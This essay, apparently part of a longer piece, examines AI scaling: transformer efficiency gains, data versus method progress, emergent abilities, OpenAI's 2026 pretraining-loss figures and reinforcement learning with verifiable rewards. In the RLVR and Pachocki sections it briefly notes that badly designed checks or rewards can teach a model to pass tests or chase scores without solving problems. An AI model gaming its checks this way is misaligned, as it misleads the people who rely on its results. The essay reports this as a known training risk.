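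Practitioners drew up this list with hindsight, and few of the methods on it have been tested in controlled experiments at large scale. The list still rules out the crudest version of pure scaling, which holds that size alone is enough. But none of these methods contains any knowledge of grammar, arithmetic or physics. They are general methods of the kind Sutton's bitter lesson recommends, and they do not include Marcus's symbolic rules.

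### Lower curves and steeper curves

Of the conditions for successful scaling, architecture has the best experimental evidence. Before the transformer, most language models were recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text as it processes it. A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token in its context and can access any of these records directly through an operation called attention.

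Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with contexts of 1,024 tokens and measured the loss at each position. On the first tokens of a passage, the LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size. After about 100 tokens the LSTMs' predictions stopped improving, while the transformers' kept improving to the end of the context. This is probably because an LSTM stores what it has read in a summary of fixed size, so it has to discard old details to make room for new ones.

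This comparison raises the question of whether the transformer gave researchers a lower scaling curve or a steeper one. Let C be compute, and write the reducible loss as A/C^a for the old design and B/C^b for the new one. The new design can then match an old run that used compute C while using less compute by a factor of

(A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents *a* and *b* are equal, C cancels, so the curve only shifts and the saving is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger, the curve is steeper and the saving grows with compute.

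Gundlach and colleagues tested this with LSTMs and transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times less, so its loss curve is steeper. They then reversed four later improvements in a modern transformer, to its activation function, normalisation, encoding of word positions and learning-rate schedule. The loss curves of the two transformer versions were almost parallel. Most of the individual improvements they tested reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the saving from replacing LSTMs, gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

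The Chinchilla correction, which divides compute better between model size and data, also saves more compute as budgets grow, although it doesn't fit the simple formula above. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 3,360-fold total saving in compute over the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6.

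These numbers bear on Gwern's suspicion that recurrent networks would also have worked with more compute. The training compute of notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a factor of 352 is roughly four years' growth. On this estimate, LSTMs would have fallen further behind but kept improving. Kaplan's curve, which is flat after 100 tokens, suggests a more serious handicap on anything that requires a long context. An LSTM also has to process a passage in order, which makes it hard to spread the work across many chips, and a count of operations doesn't reflect that.

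However, the result is extrapolated from experiments that stopped roughly five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget, and a small error in either exponent would change it a great deal. In an earlier version of the study, the total saving was over 20,000 times for 10²³ operations, and the larger budget explains only part of the difference. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap.

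### Estimating the contribution of better methods

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same level of ability. The obvious way is to pick a level, find the models that reached it and see how their training compute fell over time. The result depends heavily on which models are compared, as Anson Ho shows with an example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

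Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a statistical model instead. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Isolating *k* required models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. With that value fixed, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

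Because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it have large effects:

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly gain in compute efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The same model gives a rough split between methods and compute. Leading models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year, and better methods account for about 0.30 of that, slightly more than half. The remaining 0.25 is what the formula would give if training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to its actual growth.

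"Methods" here means everything except the quantity of compute. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for this remainder, since much of it is better data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by pairing published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text collection reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, while the newest model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

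Their test used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, which affects what counts as better data. The Pile did worse than an older collection of web pages, probably because its patents, legal opinions and computer code helped little with such questions. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think it contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible, because it prevented instability and memory shortages. A comparison at a fixed small budget doesn't capture this contribution.

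Some of the apparent gains in efficiency come from how compute is counted. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The gain looks huge if an estimate counts only the small model's training and leaves out the teacher's. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, but developers don't always disclose distillation.

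The estimates therefore differ partly because they answer different questions:

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments at one small budget, designs and data combined | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to growing budgets, compared with an LSTM | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark results of released models | 6 times (1 to 50) |
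| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess, including training after pretraining | 10 times (2 to 50) |

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept enlarging such models without inventing anything new, the models' efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would stay at twice that of ordinary transformers.

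Past progress therefore can't be divided cleanly into a share for structure and a share for compute. Nearly the same set of methods reduces the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in a small experiment and perhaps 3,360 at a 2023 budget. Most of that difference required both a better method and the money to scale it up. Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each improvement saves the same factor at every scale, but they acknowledge that they lacked the data to check this.

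### Whether compute finds the structure

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That threshold is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. Kaplan said that outside estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there points out that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more.

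Kaplan can see training records that outsiders have to guess at, so this is better evidence than another fit to public benchmarks, but it comes from one company. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, another leader of the 2020 work who is also now at Anthropic, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it doesn't have their data. If Kaplan means algorithmic progress in the usual broad sense, it includes better data and reinforcement learning as well as changes to the architecture.

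Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if developers need compute mainly to discover better methods, and less for the final training run. Anthropic's spending fits this reading. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this total includes the cost of serving customers, so its growth alone can't show how much goes to research. One estimate quoted by Transformer puts serving customers at 44% of OpenAI's compute.

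A better argument comes from the steeper curves. If a method's advantage grows with scale, a small experiment understates it, and researchers may not recognise its value until they can run a large one. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A laboratory with more compute can therefore sort good ideas from bad ones more reliably.

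However, the researchers who introduced many of the methods in this section tested them on models that are small by present standards, and Gundlach and colleagues could study them with budgets only slightly below those in some of the original papers. The history supports a limited version of the claim: compute helped researchers find which structures were worth keeping and made those structures useful, but people had usually invented them beforehand with modest resources.

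The two readings also lead to different predictions about what happens if training runs stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to slow, since most of the gains they reconstruct depended on rising budgets. Ho takes this worry seriously, but notes that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Kaplan's disclosure supports that explanation.

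A small test is only weak evidence for or against a new architecture, because it doesn't show how steeply performance improves with scale. Even the transformer's advantage was modest in the smallest experiments. Finding the slope requires measurements over several orders of magnitude.

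## From lower prediction error to new abilities

Larger models and better methods both reduce next-token prediction error. But almost everyone wants models for working code, correct proofs or useful advice, so scaling is worth its cost only if lower prediction error leads to these results. There is a good argument that it should, and OpenAI has now published four years of data that can be used to test it.

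### Why prediction calls for knowledge

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which he treats as equivalent to a predictor. The higher the probability a model assigns to a token, the less space the token takes to store. A token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so one with a probability of 1 in 8 takes about 3 bits. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 on OpenAI's code comes to 1.43 bits per token, so a million tokens would fit into about 179 kilobytes, compared with 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76. Random characters can't be compressed, so any saving has to come from regularities the model has learned.

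Some regularities are superficial, such as how programmers indent their code, but others require computation to predict. Suppose a model has to predict the expected answer in a test that checks whether a function returns the median of 7, 1 and 4. A model that has learned only that such tests often end in a small number might give "4" a probability of 0.10, for a loss of 2.30, while one that computes the median might give it 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Memorising earlier tests doesn't help much, because the numbers differ from test to test.

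Other text likewise depends on facts, calculations and intentions, which is why Gwern argued that perfect prediction would require real understanding. This argument is much more convincing for a perfect predictor than for a real one. If one token in 500 requires a calculation like the median, learning to do it lowers the average loss by only 0.0045. Slightly better guesses about variable names could lower it by the same amount, so a developer couldn't tell from the average which improvement the model had made.

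### Emergence and the choice of score

Early evidence suggested that new abilities appear abruptly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the scores jumped. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion. On the MMLU exam questions, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did far better.

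Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the answers. Of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% appeared under either exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer, or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only when the right option gets the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they also found that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance.

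A made-up example shows how exact match can produce a jump. Suppose the correct answer is 20 tokens long and the model's average loss on those tokens is ℓ. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the chance of writing the whole answer correctly is e^(−20ℓ). Let ℓ halve with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute | Loss per token (ℓ) | Typical probability of each correct token | Chance that all 20 are correct |
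|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

The loss doesn't change suddenly in any row. But on a test of 100 questions, the first two models would almost certainly score zero and the third would get about two answers right. A graph of the scores would be flat, then climb steeply.

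Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But changing the score does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size, but on some tests, including MMLU, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, even when it was measured with smoother scores.

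The metric reply also matters less in practice because many valuable tasks are all or nothing. A program with one wrong token may not run, and one false step invalidates a proof. If each step of a 1,000-step argument is 99% reliable, the whole argument is correct 0.004% of the time. At 99.9%, it is correct 37% of the time. Models can check and repair their own work, so the real relation is probably less steep, but steady improvement in each step's reliability could still look like a sudden breakthrough to anyone who counts finished proofs.

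### Forecasting scores from compute

The example also suggests a way to forecast such scores. Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate, but its negative logarithm follows a simple power law, which researchers can fit on small models and extend to larger ones. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI used much the same method to predict the model's pass rate on a set of short programming problems from models that used no more than a thousandth of the compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

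*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of formula fits several popular benchmarks, using models with up to 17 billion parameters and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Predicting accuracy directly from compute gave better forecasts than the usual method of predicting a loss and then converting it to accuracy, because the errors of the two steps compound.

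However, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published data and found that task scores closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.010 to the right answer and 0.009 to the most likely wrong answer, while a larger model assigns them 0.020 and 0.021. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but gets the question wrong, while the smaller model gets it right.

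Combining many benchmarks smooths out such accidents. Epoch AI tested how well several types of curve predicted capability results outside the data used to fit them. On three of four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Forecasts of broad capability can therefore work reasonably well for a while, but extending the earlier trend for non-reasoning models would not have predicted the reasoning models' higher starting point or faster improvement.

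### The GPT-4.5 episode

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, became the standard evidence that further pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. The publication Transformer reports that many people found the model disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 followed that summer and, by Epoch's estimate, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue that pattern.

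Figures from December 2026 put the episode in a different light. In response to Pachocki's post, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and compared loss with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The scores here come from Anthropic's internal version of the index, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

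| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, as the scaling laws predict. It also scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which was also not a reasoning model. It looked poor because o1 and o3 had gained far more through reinforcement learning, even though their base models (the models as pretraining leaves them) were hardly better than GPT-4o's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

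Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that Kaplan concluded loss misses much of what makes models capable.

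OpenAI also had practical reasons to limit pretraining. You estimated that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably more. It needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Its researchers had also found ways to get more ability from the same compute. Transformer concluded in October 2025 that pretraining had only paused, and Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

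### The fall in loss during 2026

OpenAI's loss data supports the idea of a pause. According to Zvi, loss stayed flat for a long time after GPT-4, except for a dip with GPT-4.5, until GPT-5.3 ended the flat period. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation text and reported a loss of 0.819, which it described as close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI then reached a loss of about 0.76.

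Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these figures use natural logarithms, so GPT-3.5's 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.69 and 0.76 to 2.14.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that the groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model at about 0.76. The timing is suggestive, but the evidence comes from one company and one change of model. Zvi accepts the account but doubts that it shows what caused the results, since nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time.

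METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the change of pace by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal one (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The second line is fitted to less than a year of data, and Techkoll reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up range from about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

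One would expect the opposite from scaling laws, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the previous one did.

One way to judge the acceleration is to ask how fast effective compute (actual compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) would have had to grow. The answer depends on the floor for OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. Using Epoch's version of the Chinchilla formula, in which ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, and starting from a loss of 0.90, the required growth is:

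| Assumed floor | Yearly growth for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 16 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | about 60 times |

Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, and training compute at the frontier was growing four or five times a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 27 times a year. By this rough standard, the pace in 2026 was not extraordinary, and the earlier pace was very slow. The formula is based on web text and may not carry over to code, so the table is only a plausibility check.

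#### Catching up, or speeding up?

The table best fits the explanation that OpenAI neglected pretraining for about two years and then caught up. Anthropic's curve gives this some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared, but the flat period seems to have been largely limited to OpenAI. Its cause is less clear. OpenAI may have chosen to use its chips for reasoning models, or it may have taken two years to solve technical problems with large training runs.

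In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. Outsiders can't separate the effects of research and compute because OpenAI plotted its losses against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the acceleration came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Kaplan claims that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, which suggests that better methods could account for a lot of the acceleration, though the claim was about capabilities in general.

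AI assistance is another possible cause. Pachocki gives it a smaller share of the credit but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He also thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The evidence for a large effect so far comes from Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler explanation. The slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that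 to AI doing research. Anthropic's trend changed similarly in late 2025, which could be the same one-off gain arriving later. This dispute is about capability scores and doesn't directly explain OpenAI's loss.

#### A possible measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of measurement. Zvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

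The tokens may also have changed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text the same way, but GPT-4o splits it differently, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If the newer method makes tokens 10% longer on average, each token contains more information, so a model of the same quality would have a 10% higher loss per token. GPT-4's 0.91 would become about 1.00, and the apparent standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would be real progress. This could make the early years look flatter than they were, but it couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokens changed again.

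A change in training data could explain some of that fall. The test consists entirely of code, so a developer could lower the loss by raising the share of code in the training data, without making the model better at much else. Raschka mentions that share as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains in pretraining. But the faint acceleration in Anthropic's curve makes it less likely that the whole effect comes from OpenAI's test.

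### Why capability scores show no matching break

If loss tracks intelligence, capability scores should also have started rising faster in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in the trend at that point in either ECI or its own capability index. The clearest break in ECI's trend came in April 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, the best score began to grow 90% faster. Reasoning models arrived at roughly that time, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat.

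METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December 2026. Models differ in how well they predict a single token, which is what loss measures, and in how well they use many tokens, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning and noticing a mistake in it. Capability indices let models use as many tokens as they need, so scores on them depend on both abilities.

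On this account, the source of progress in OpenAI's models changed over time. In 2024 and 2025 the models got better at using many tokens, while the quality of each prediction hardly changed. In 2026 their predictions improved quickly, and if their use of long outputs was improving more slowly by then, the overall score could have kept rising at the same rate. Such a balance would be something of a coincidence, although a company might produce it by moving researchers and chips from one kind of training to the other.

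METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Developers should be able to test it by making the same models answer immediately, without written reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should show a break in early 2026.

The units may also be part of the problem. A capability index has no natural scale, so ten points at the top need not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down, and progress that looks steady on one scale can accelerate on another. The missing break is therefore weaker evidence against loss as a measure of intelligence than it first seems, and the steep fall in loss is also weaker evidence of a leap in intelligence.

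### Pachocki's doubts about the measure

Pachocki published the losses to propose that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. He listed four weaknesses of loss as a shared measure:

- Developers use different test text and different training data, so it is hard to compare their numbers.
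- Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the floor, and as models approach it, smaller reductions in loss should bring larger gains in intelligence.

Developers could partly solve the problem of comparing losses. Microsoft's figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because both companies used the same test text and tokens. Where the tokens differ, developers could divide the total loss by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens, as Microsoft suggests. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model has an unfair advantage if its training data resembles the test text, so Patel and Han didn't use loss to compare old and new training methods. Pachocki similarly argues that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor measure of their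 general abilities because of what OpenAI trained them on.

The third weakness worries Kaplan most. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. IT之家 reports that Kaplan also thinks developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

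The unknown floor is the biggest obstacle to testing Pachocki's view. If loss falls more slowly while abilities keep improving, that is what he would expect near the floor. If both slow down, the floor might be further away. Without an independent estimate of how predictable the code is, almost any pattern can be made to fit his view.

Pachocki's one fairly definite prediction is that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. At METR's rate for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. He says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

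## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024, had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored about 14 points higher on the ECI, by Epoch AI's published figures. OpenAI had the model write a long chain of thought before answering and used reinforcement learning to make those chains end in correct answers more often. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all the major general-purpose models. Whether o1's gain is a success for scaling depends on what the longer reasoning and the reinforcement learning each add.

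### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer calculates each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. Attention gives every layer access to all the earlier tokens, so a longer prompt means more arithmetic, but the model does the extra arithmetic in parallel. The number of steps it can take in sequence, each using the result of the last, depends on the number of layers, so it is the same for "2 + 2" as for a difficult proof.

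Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and a prompt lists instructions for rearranging them:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and third cups | C B A D E |
| Move the last cup to the front | E C B A D |
| Swap the second and fourth cups | E A B C D |

Each instruction is a permutation, so finding the final order means composing them all. A model with 100 layers can't apply 1,000 instructions one at a time before it answers. It could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million. But longer lists still need more rounds, and a model's number of layers is fixed, so for any given model some lists are too long.

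A chain of thought avoids this limit. If the model writes down the order after each instruction, it needs only the previous line and the next instruction to work out each new line. Each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, which adds another full pass through the layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length *n*:

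| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, with no known practical example |
| Proportional to *n* | Any task that needs a fixed number of memory states, such as the cups, which have 120 possible orders |
| Proportional to *n*² | Whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
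| Any power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

With no limit on the length of the chain, a transformer can simulate any computer program, as the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes. These theorems make several assumptions:

- The numbers inside the model have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.
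- Some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true. For the cups, the conjecture is that no fixed-depth shortcut exists, which nobody has proved.
- For the positive results, each attention head divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects and ignores the rest.
- Also for the positive results, a token can't attend to itself, and the model can normalise a chosen part of its internal vector. Both differ slightly from standard practice.

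The limits apply with or without the last two assumptions. But the positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. The limits also concern inputs that can grow without bound, so they don't explain every failure on a short problem. For example, a model with 100 layers has more than enough depth to combine a million permutations in pairs, if it learns how.

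Still, the theorems identify a limit on consecutive steps that ordinary scaling raises very slowly. More data or wider layers don't raise it at all, and each added layer raises it by a fixed amount. GPT-3's architecture already allowed models to write intermediate steps, but earlier models mainly lacked the ability to write long chains that worked. Pretraining probably taught them little about this, because people usually publish finished solutions and leave out the false starts.

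### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, teaches a model to write better chains without anyone writing them as examples. One round goes like this:

1. The developer chooses a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a coding task with tests.
2. The current model writes several attempts, each with its own chain of thought.
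3. The program gives a reward of 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to the others.
4. The training algorithm makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more probable and those in worse-than-average attempts less probable.

A common version scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, including tokens in any bad steps before a correct answer. A badly designed check can also teach the model to pass it without solving the problem.

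When all 16 attempts get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a success only 1.6% of the time. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

RLVR has also taken little compute relative to its effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to a pretrained model, using 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek's released reasoning model, R1, at 139.7 on the ECI and V3, which shares its base model, at 133.1. R1 had some further training, so the comparison is rough, but non-reasoning models took about a year to gain 6.6 points. By Epoch's version of the Chinchilla formula, 3.75% more pretraining compute would have reduced the reducible loss by only 0.7%.

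That is good evidence that introducing RLVR was a structural change. Epoch AI similarly attributed o1's gains to a major algorithmic innovation, not to a lot more training compute. Developers then scaled up reinforcement learning. OpenAI used over ten times as much compute for it on o3 as on o1, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

### How far more reinforcement learning goes

Pretraining loss falls along a power law, but results from RLVR follow an S-shaped curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time measuring it, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and recorded the share of attempts on them that succeeded. Their formula is

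R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, and in one set of comparisons its B was about 2. With those values and an invented starting rate of 20%, the formula gives:

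| Compute relative to C_mid | Share of possible gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 6% | 22% |
| ½ | 20% | 28% |
| 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 2 | 80% | 53% |
| 4 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | 99% | 61% |

Compared with pretraining, a run like this improves quickly and then levels off. Beyond about four times C_mid, more compute yields almost no further improvement unless something raises the performance ceiling.

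Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices raise the performance ceiling, while others mainly affect how fast a run reaches it. The ceiling depended on the exact formula for the updates, the number of problems per update, the maximum length of an answer and the size of the model. It also depended on numerical precision. The software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them give slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the updates are very sensitive to this difference. Calculating the final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

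The choices that mainly affected speed included how the writing of attempts overlaps with training, how the algorithm averages over attempts, and how it rescales their scores. The division between choices that affect speed and those that affect the ceiling isn't strict. In one experiment, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling, although the paper's summary lists choices of this kind under speed. And once the researchers had combined all their best choices, undoing any one of them hardly changed the ceiling.

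Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings, so small experiments can mislead developers here, as they can with architectures. The curve lets developers spot this early. In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. That is a much shorter extrapolation than the thousandfold one OpenAI made before GPT-4, and it applies to new problems from the same collection. No formula yet combines reinforcement learning with model size and pretraining.

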